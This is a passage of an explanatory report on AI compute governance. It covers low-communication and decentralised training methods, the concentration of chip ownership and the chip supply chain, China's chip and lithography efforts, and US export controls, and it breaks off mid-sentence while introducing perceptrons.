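Moving data can slow training even inside a single cluster. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, a three-month run of more than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be inefficient because moving data would start to take longer than the calculations.

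### One company linking its own sites

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements that often go by the same name. They call training *distributed* when one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, and *decentralised* when many parties contribute hardware and no central organisation is in charge. They say OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5 was distributed. Their example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained with outside contributors on different continents.

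Companies want to distribute training mainly because it is hard to find several gigawatts of electricity in one place, while many existing power plants have a few hundred megawatts to spare. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an example with 23 sites in the eastern United States, drawing 10 gigawatts in total and connected by 4,800 km of fibre. Together they would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, using 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP over about 100 days.

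The plan works because such a large model can learn from very large batches. With batches of about 1.1 billion tokens, the sites would calculate for nearly five seconds between exchanges. Each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, including only 0.024 seconds for the signal to travel. The run would last at most five days longer than on one site.

Each link would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch estimates that the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The estimate assumes that the developer has already solved the problem of coordinating chips within each site. The run is also larger than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the size at which Epoch, in another analysis, expects data movement to become a serious obstacle.

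Epoch still expects companies to prefer big campuses where they can get the power. Long links add points of failure, and a developer would need permits from many local authorities. A future training method might also need more communication, which would favour a single site. Real examples of distributed training have been more modest. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

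### How low-communication training works

Epoch's example uses ordinary training and very fast links. With slow links, developers have to change the training method. The best-known alternative is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Google researchers introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Each site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the data.
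2. Each site trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, often between 30 and 500.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved since the round began.
4. The sites average these changes and use the result to update a shared model.
5. Every site replaces its copy with the shared model, and the next round begins.

In symbols, the average change is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

- M is the number of copies.
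- θ_old is the weights of the shared model at the start of the round.
- θ_m is the weights of copy m at the end of it.
- Δ is the average change, which the method treats as if it were a gradient.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites lower it to 0.90 and 0.94. The changes are 0.10 and 0.06, so their average, Δ, is 0.08. Plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. DiLoCo also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so it moves the weight below 0.92 if those rounds lowered it too. This produces much better models than plain averaging.

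If the sites communicate once every 100 steps, they send a hundredth as much data. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated how fast the links would have to be for a model with 405 billion parameters:

| Method | Gigabits per second to keep chips busy 50% of the time | To keep them busy 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
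| Ordinary data parallelism | 126.5 | 323.8 |
| DiLoCo, every 10 steps | 19.3 | 184.2 |
| DiLoCo, every 100 steps | 2.0 | 33.9 |
| DiLoCo, every 300 steps | 0.7 | 13.3 |

A company with its own fibre can easily reach these speeds. But even the lowest is more than ten times the upload speed of a home connection, so training over the internet requires reducing bandwidth further.

Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of DiLoCo, avoids a single burst of traffic by having the sites exchange a different part of the weights at each of several points in the round. The sites also keep training while the data travels and apply the shared update a few steps late. If the delay is short, the model is hardly any worse.

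Another is compression, in which a site can round each number to a few bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest to add to later rounds. The training of Covenant-72B, which took place over the internet, used both methods. For each block of 4,096 numbers, a site sent the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That makes 896 bits, about 1/146 of the 131,072 needed to send every number at 32 bits.

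### What it costs in quality

Training copies separately is not equivalent to training one model, and the copies drift apart between exchanges. To measure the damage, Charles and colleagues trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, fitted scaling laws to the results, and used these to choose the settings for models of 4 and 10 billion. The copies exchanged data every 30 steps. The table gives the difference in loss from ordinary training, where a plus sign means DiLoCo did worse:

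| Separate copies | 35 million parameters | 2.4 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.7% | −0.1% | −0.19% |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.3% | +0.29% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.1% | not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models grow and disappears with two copies, which helps a company that wants to join two or three sites. But the penalty for four copies was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion, so the trend is less clear for the largest models tested. DiLoCo's update rule also helps by itself. A single 10-billion-parameter copy trained with it beat ordinary training by 0.19%. Compared with that single copy, two copies did no better and four did about 0.5% worse.

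Making up a small difference in loss can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI calculates from these results that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times the compute of a centralised one. This extrapolates far beyond eight copies, so the true figure could be very different.

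Google has since developed DiLoCo further, mainly to deal with hardware failures. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), the groups of chips no longer wait for each other. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, gives more influence to those that have processed more data, and sends back the shared model weights. If a group breaks down, the others carry on and it rejoins later.

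The benefit grows with the number of chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million loses one about every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a cluster, ordinary training spent 58% of the time on useful work, even when it could continue without the broken chips. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups spent 88%. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under the simulated failures scored about the same on standard tests with either method.

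The method matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters, and in a smaller test it combined two generations of Google's chips. But the million chips were simulated, and the real experiments used thousands. Frontier models are also far larger than 9 billion parameters. Big companies will probably adopt low-communication training for reliability, even inside a single campus, which would then make it easier to spread training across sites.

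### Training by many parties over the internet

Decentralised training has to cope with slow links, contributors who come and go, and contributors who cheat. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* what they call the largest decentralised pre-training run so far. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system rewarded useful work. A validator checked whether a sample of the contributions lowered the model's loss, and looked for signs that contributors had copied each other.

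In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds communicating. At most 20 participants contributed to any one round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which is more than a hobbyist would typically have. The run was still partly centralised, because it relied on the validator and on storage from one company, Cloudflare.

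The next table compares the model with two earlier decentralised models and two trained in ordinary clusters. The compute figures use the approximation C ≈ 6ND. Guessing on MMLU's multiple-choice questions gives a score of about 25%.

| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | decentralised | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
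| Consilience | decentralised | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | decentralised | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| K2 (from the LLM360 project) | centralised | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | centralised | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is a large improvement on earlier decentralised models. It roughly matches two centralised models trained with similar compute, though it did worse than both on some tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training data make the comparison imprecise, but the results suggest that training over the internet did not seriously harm the model's performance.

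Covenant-72B is far behind the frontier. Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much compute to train, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. After fine-tuning, Covenant-72B scored 67.4% on MMLU, slightly below the smallest of the Llama 3 models from 2024. Kryś and colleagues reported in July 2025 that decentralised-training start-ups had raised about $145 million and hoped to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, is still much weaker than o3.

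Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because most of the work is generating attempts, and the machines that do this can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 machines to train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training, less of a run may need to happen in one cluster. But INTELLECT-2 seems to have done worse than the model it started from, and Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

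DiLoCo also requires each participant to hold a full copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. Other researchers divide the model among participants, as the start-up Pluralis did to train a model with 8 billion parameters. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes training each block of layers separately, but tests the idea only on very small models.

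### How far decentralised runs could grow

Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for recent frontier models. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts that the faster rate can last that long and thinks that finding enough hardware will be harder than overcoming slow connections.

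Epoch uses two earlier networks to estimate how large decentralised networks for AI training could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, reached a peak of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, 100 days of training would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch concludes that today's decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger.

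Both comparisons are loose. Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's raw speed doesn't translate directly to AI training, which is a different kind of work. Bitcoin's size shows how much people will invest when a network pays them, but it is unclear whether a shared AI model could pay as much.

Epoch's estimate that rapid growth could last another three to six years is also hard to reconcile with its growth rate of 20-fold a year. At that rate, runs would grow from the size of Covenant-72B to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 months and to 3 × 10²⁷ in just under three years. So decentralised training would either reach its limits sooner than Epoch says or grow more slowly than it has so far. Either way, Epoch's main conclusion that these runs won't catch up with the frontier this decade looks sound. They could still produce models as capable as the frontier models of a few years earlier, and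 more cheaply as methods improve.

### Who owns AI compute, and where it is

A few companies own most AI compute, but it is spread over many sites. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022. The largest data centre at the end of 2025, which Anthropic was using, had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, less than 2% of the world total of 15.7 million.

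The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so the data list those chips under the cloud companies. Even the best-resourced developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta) together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. The rest is used for things like recommendation systems and other customers' projects. In principle, a lot of this hardware could be used for training, though most of it belongs to the same few owners.

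Ownership is even more concentrated by country. All five of the largest owners are American. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips. A government that wants to inspect a data centre needs to know where it is, and ownership is only a rough guide to location, because American companies build data centres abroad and Chinese companies can rent compute overseas.

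Going by these figures, one company's distributed training is less of a problem for governments than it might appear. If Microsoft links ten of its sites, governments still have only one company to question, and the sites are still very large. A decentralised run, by contrast, has many owners, some of whom may be anonymous.

### Ball's argument against compute thresholds

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that spreading out training could defeat rules based on compute. He was writing soon after the veto of SB 1047, which would have made data centres check the identity of any customer using enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Ball objects that people could learn from such a rule how to avoid it, since a developer could divide a run among several data centres and stay below the threshold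 at each. He did not expect the leading American companies to do this and was more worried about other actors.

Ball acknowledged what was still unknown, including whether a training run could combine data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips. Covenant-72B has since combined hardware from many owners, and Google's experiments have mixed two generations of its own chips, though both were far below frontier scale. Ball also thought progress was very likely because almost everyone in AI research would benefit from better methods for spreading out training, and that prediction has held up well.

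His argument is strongest against rules that each data centre applies on its own. A requirement to report a run's total FLOP would still cover a split run, though research from MIRI suggests that distributed training could weaken rules that rely on finding large clusters. Kryś and colleagues think cloud providers might be able to detect split runs, but would find it difficult unless they shared information with each other.

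Kryś and colleagues expect controls on chip supply to stay relevant even if training spreads across many sites, because low-communication training does not reduce the number of chips a run needs. The biggest companies can also adopt any method that works for their smaller rivals, and they have far more hardware to run it on.

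## Why chip supply is concentrated and what could disperse it

Even a developer that spreads its training over many sites needs chips, and almost all good AI chips come from a single supply chain. At several stages of that chain, no more than three firms can do the work. But leadership in the chip industry has moved between countries before, and China is spending heavily on its own supply chain.

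### From design to finished chip

Most companies that design AI chips own no chip factories. To compare their output, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into H100 equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips delivered. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in the same unit:

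| Designer | H100 equivalents shipped | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Epoch AI says estimates like these could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and it is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon. Nvidia's share is well below the 90% it held in 2024 because the 2024 figure counted only graphics processors and so left out the other kinds of chip that Google and Amazon design. Google holds more AI compute than any other company because of its own chips, according to Epoch AI.

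A chip factory uses light to print the design onto a silicon wafer, one layer at a time. Kwang and Lee describe the two main methods in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines typically use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the better "immersion" machines focus it more sharply through a thin layer of water. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which prints finer patterns in fewer steps. A factory that has only DUV machines can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times, but this is slow and adds chances for error.

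ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and also makes most of the DUV machines. An EUV machine costs around $250 million, according to a Reuters report published in Daily Sabah as *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The machine weighs 180 tons. It fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce EUV light, then focuses the light with mirrors that take the German company Zeiss months to make.

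TSMC makes processors for all four American designers in the table. It earned about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 and a larger share for the most advanced chips, where Samsung and Intel are its only close rivals.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking ordinary memory chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron make nearly all of it, and SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia alone will use 52% of the world's HBM in 2026.

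The last stage is packaging. A single piece of processor silicon can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so Nvidia's Blackwell joins two pieces with eight stacks of memory on a base of dense copper wiring. TSMC does much of this packaging as well. Its packages can now hold 5.5 times the area of the largest single piece, and it plans to reach 14 times by 2028.

Competition has grown mainly in chip design, where it does the least to disperse supply. When Google takes business from Nvidia, TSMC still makes the chips using ASML's machines.

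### What keeps the chain concentrated

Developing a new process or machine costs a huge amount, no matter how many units a company then sells, and this favours big firms. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and spent billions of euros before the technology produced commercial chips in 2019. Suppose two chipmakers each spend $10 billion developing a process, and one sells two million wafers while the other sells 200,000. Development adds $5,000 to the cost of each wafer for the larger firm and $50,000 for the smaller one. The smaller firm has to charge more or lose money, and either way it has less to spend on the next process.

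Large producers also learn to waste less silicon. Every wafer has some defects, and a single defect can ruin a chip. If the defects are scattered at random, the yield, which is the share of chips that work, is

Y = e^(−D × A)

- Y is the yield.
- D is the number of defects per square centimetre.
- A is the area of the chip in square centimetres.

Engineers reduce the defect density, D, by tracing defects to their causes, and they find more causes when they process more wafers. A low D is especially important for AI chips because they are so large. Industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* put the yield of advanced chips made on China's older lithography machines at about 40%, compared with a usual 80%. If both figures applied to a chip of 400 square millimetres, the older machines would produce about four times as many defects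 per square centimetre. For a chip of 665 square millimetres, their yield would fall to 22%, while the usual yield would fall only to 69%. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 had two processor pieces of about 665 square millimetres, while its 2026 chip has two of about 400, and Epoch thinks yield is the likely reason for the change.

New toolmakers have trouble getting the same experience. The Vietnamese outlet Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc* reports that a chipmaker takes about a year to evaluate an entirely new lithography machine before ordering more, and at least another year to approve it for each layer of a chip. A chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to spend that time.

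Some of the knowledge needed to build an EUV machine exists only in people's heads. Reuters' sources say that China could hardly have copied one without former ASML engineers, whom it attracted with signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. About 100 recent graduates on the project also take lithography machines apart and reassemble them, while a camera over each desk records their work. Barnett notes that new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature.

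A rival to ASML would also need new suppliers. A DUV machine contains tens of thousands of parts. According to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei sfida ASML*, Zeiss sells its projection lenses only to ASML, and nearly all the lasers come from Japan's Gigaphoton or from Cymer, which ASML owns.

Nvidia has a further advantage in CUDA, the software that most developers use to program its chips. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei's chip design arm says the software barrier has shrunk in the past 18 months, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Huawei has an interest in saying so, but Google's success with its own chips also suggests that Nvidia's software is a weaker barrier to competitors than TSMC's manufacturing experience.

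### How leadership has moved before

These advantages have not protected every leader. Memory chips and lithography machines were both American industries at first, and in both cases leadership moved twice:

| Industry | Shift | Newcomer starts | Newcomer leads | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | United States to Japan | early 1970s | about 1982 | about 10 years |
| Memory chips | Japan to South Korea | 1983 (Samsung) | 1992 (Samsung) | about 9 years |
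| Lithography | United States to Japan | about 1980 (Nikon) | mid-1980s | about 5 years |
| Lithography | Japan to the Netherlands | 1984 (ASML) | about 2002 | about 18 years |

The dates depend on how one measures leadership. Samsung became the largest maker of memory chips in 1992, but South Korea as a whole did not pass Japan until the late 1990s.

Supply dispersed only during each transition, when buyers could choose between suppliers in two countries. Most of the losing companies then left the market. Intel, which launched the first successful memory chip of the modern type in 1970, left that business in 1985. Japan's last large producer, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it. More than a dozen companies once made lithography machines, and Soha counts three that remain: ASML, Nikon and Canon.

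The record suggests that concentration lasts longer than any particular leader. Compute controls also depend on where the leader is based. When leadership in lithography moved to the Netherlands, the United States lost its own producers but kept some influence, because ASML's machines contain American technology, including Cymer's light sources. Under its "foreign direct product rule", the US government claims the right to restrict foreign goods that depend on such technology. It would have no comparable influence over a Chinese market leader with Chinese suppliers, even if the industry remained as concentrated.

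The earlier shifts may make China's task look easier than it is. Samsung licensed its first memory design from Micron, and both Japanese and Korean companies could buy foreign equipment and sell to American customers. US controls deny China much of this. But China is copying machines that already work. Jeff Koch, an analyst at SemiAnalysis and a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that a Chinese EUV machine is technically feasible and "just a question of timeline".

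### Samsung, Intel, Rapidus and new kinds of lithography

Companies in allied countries could disperse part of the supply chain sooner than China can. Samsung already makes both advanced processors and HBM. Intel led the world in chip manufacturing until TSMC overtook it in the late 2010s, and is now trying to win outside customers. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with large government subsidies, aims to mass-produce chips in 2027 with a process similar to TSMC's most advanced, although it has never run a commercial factory.

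If these companies succeed, the world will depend less on Taiwan, and a system for tracking new chips will have more factories to cover. But all three use ASML's EUV machines and operate in countries that cooperate at least partly with American controls, so their success would not by itself give China another source of chips.

New lithography methods could eventually have a bigger effect. The American start-up Substrate is working on X-ray lithography, and Canon sells machines that stamp patterns onto silicon instead of printing them with light. Neither method has yet been proven for making advanced processors in volume, and chipmakers have to put any new machine through the same slow approval. Barnett considers the most disruptive possibility, making AI chips without huge factories, speculative and unlikely in the near term.

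### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Only China is seriously trying to build a separate chip supply chain. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, called Ascend, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, now manufactures most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of these chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are far more powerful, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia. That is just under 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% at the ends of Epoch's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei.

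The memory for these chips comes from several places:

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled before 2026 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese firms bought a one-off stockpile of more than ten million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024, and Epoch expects it to run out this year. Huawei has designed one version of its newest chip, the Ascend 950, to work without HBM. That version works fairly well for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's prompt, but is much less suited to generating the answer, which requires constantly fetching data from memory.

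Even 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high an estimate. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, had 9.5% of world revenue from ordinary memory chips but was only at the trial stage with a recent type of HBM. Huawei was selling chips with its own brand of HBM but had not said who made the memory.

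Processor manufacturing seems to be a looser limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, while Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of Ascend processors. But Huawei also uses SMIC for its phone chips, and other Chinese designers want the same wafers. One of them, Cambricon, hoped to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

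Epoch estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. By the same estimate, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, for a total difference of nearly 200-fold. In 2028, it has only 11 times as much HBM, because Chinese production is growing quickly, but gets nine times as much compute per gigabyte, so the difference is still about 100-fold. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output, but this would cost over $40 billion and Epoch considers it implausible.

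The 1% figure leaves out chips that use memory other than HBM. If each of the 750,000 such chips in 2026 is about half as fast as an H100, they add about 375,000 H100 equivalents, or 1.6% of Nvidia's output. China can therefore make more AI compute from its own parts than the HBM estimate suggests, though much of it is suited to a narrower range of work.

Chinese processors will probably stay behind too. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's latest chips. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei has since moved its next generation forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). That may shorten the lag slightly,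 but releasing a chip earlier doesn't increase the supply of memory.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of processor silicon. It already does this in a phone chip, and it expects to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Its first Ascend chip with stacked layers is due in 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack much denser silicon in 2028.

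Huawei's 2026 production is only about 4% of Nvidia's output, a very small share in a race between countries, but on paper it could train eight models of Grok 4's size at once in about four months. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in a year. That is less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but about as much as all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2025. So an agreement that nobody should train a certain kind of model would already need China's cooperation.

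Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips for training. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek and others use domestic chips mainly for inference, although DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips in Inner Mongolia.

### China's lithography machines

SMIC makes Huawei's processors on DUV machines from ASML. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

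China has just started making its own immersion DUV machines. In July, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) described the programme as moving towards limited commercial use. The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna plans to build about five machines this year and 20 in 2027, but Soha notes that no chipmaker has confirmed using them in production. Another Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng, plans to build 12 by the end of 2026. If both companies meet their targets, the new machines will add about 5% to the number China already has.

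Yuliangsheng's Chinese-built machine uses German lenses from Zeiss, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Industry insiders suspect that Yuliangsheng bought them second-hand, according to *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, an account of a Financial Times investigation by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網. SMIC has tested the machine and used it to make 7-nanometre chips through repeated exposures. The machine could need several more years of testing and adjustment to match the productivity of ASML's equivalent.

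The EUV project is at a much earlier stage. According to Reuters, a team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. It nearly fills a factory floor and produces EUV light, but at the time of the report it had not made a working chip. The main obstacle was matching the precision of Zeiss's optics. The government was targeting 2028 for working chips, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date.

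Outside forecasts are more cautious. Based on patents, the bank UBS thinks China is about where ASML was in 2004, 15 years before ASML's EUV machines produced commercial chips. It expects China to mass-produce immersion DUV machines within two to five years but does not think EUV is feasible in the next decade. Patents are a weak guide to whether a machine will run reliably, but there is also some direct evidence. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes a Chinese source that produces 15 watts and is three to five years from the market. ASML's machines use several hundred watts.

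The target dates are also for the first working chips, not volume production. ASML took about 18 years to go from a prototype to commercial chips. Even if China were twice as fast, it would not have commercial EUV chips until about 2034.

### US export rules in late 2026

The United States has restricted China's access to chips in stages. It barred American firms from supplying Huawei without a licence in 2019, and that year the Netherlands, under American pressure, stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the whole country. The Dutch government restricted sales of the best DUV machines in 2023, and the United States restricted sales of HBM in December 2024.

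The Trump administration then loosened the rules on chips, allowing Nvidia to sell the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell, to Chinese customers case by case. Few of these sales went ahead. By the time Nvidia had permission, Chinese officials were pushing companies to buy domestic chips, and Nvidia has since said it has stopped selling the H200 there. A Commerce Department rule from November 2026 takes a first step towards blocking Chinese firms from renting clusters abroad that could train advanced models.

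Congress may soon go much further. In early December, Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that its leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as advanced as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism that tracks their location or inventory.
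- The MATCH Act would extend equipment controls to most of the DUV machines that China can still buy, and would press the Netherlands and Japan to do the same.

Reports differ on the deadline for allies to comply with the MATCH Act. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 150 days, while Hindustan Times gives eight months. After the deadline, the United States could apply its rules to foreign companies directly. The Dutch government has called this unacceptable, and the European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill.

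### Whether the controls slowed China or sped up its substitution

There is good evidence that export controls have reduced China's chip output so far. Three anonymous sources familiar with the EUV project told Reuters that the controls had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. The sources had no obvious reason to flatter American policy. David Dai, an analyst at Bernstein, says Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. Huawei has raised the price of one Ascend chip by 60%, citing a shortage of components.

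*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the controls. It points out that DeepSeek's researchers rated Huawei's then-best chip at only 60% of an H100's performance, and that the H200 is far better for training than anything else available in China.

Some of the gap would exist even without export controls. Chinese chipmaking was behind before 2019, and nobody knows how much SMIC would have achieved with EUV machines. The controls also had large loopholes. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024 as Chinese companies stockpiled machines. Two memory makers now have enough DUV machines for three more years of expansion.

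The case that export controls sped up China's switch to local suppliers is strongest for chipmaking equipment. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. One possible reason, according to its analyst Lin Qingyuan, is that Chinese factories that can't rely on ASML have to work with local toolmakers, which then get the production experience they used to lack. TecnoAndroid adds that SMIC would never have risked its yields on experimental machines under normal conditions.

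But China wanted its own chip industry well before the controls. It announced its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015 and began recruiting foreign-based chip experts aggressively in 2019. Bernstein's figure also covers every kind of chipmaking tool, and in lithography the local share is still tiny. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes one industry expert who calls the momentum "unstoppable", but even this article quotes a Chinese economist who says that advanced manufacturing still lags behind.

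The substitution argument is weaker for finished chips. Critics of the controls say that banning Nvidia's chips hands the Chinese market to Huawei, and Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, claims that Huawei's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. But he also says that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet even domestic demand. While that shortage lasts, more Nvidia sales would mostly add to China's compute and take little business from Huawei. The critics' argument will be stronger once Huawei can meet demand.

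On present evidence, export controls have delayed China's advanced chip production by several years, but have also given Chinese toolmakers customers they would not otherwise have had. The benefit to toolmakers could eventually outweigh the delay, but probably not before China has working EUV machines.

The two effects conflict most directly over servicing. IO+ reports that yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining its machines. But a pseudonymous lithography veteran told Hindustan Times that the abandoned machines would probably go to Shanghai Aishengna, which could take them apart and hire ASML's local staff. Congress has since softened this part of the MATCH Act, which would now require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines instead of banning the work outright.

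## AI methods that were abandoned, and what the record predicts

Controls on AI chips lose their value if AI stops needing those chips. AI researchers have dropped leading methods several times, but a field can abandon a method and still use as much compute as before, or more. The relevant question for compute controls is whether each change made researchers less reliant on compute or only changed how they used it.

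### Perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. The New York Times reported that the perceptron would one day walk, talk and be "conscious of its existence", according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 if it is not. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, it outputs 1 when

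w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and θ is the threshold. Rosenblatt showed that such a machine could learn any classification that its weights could represent. But they can't represent some very simple ones, such as "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. That would require:

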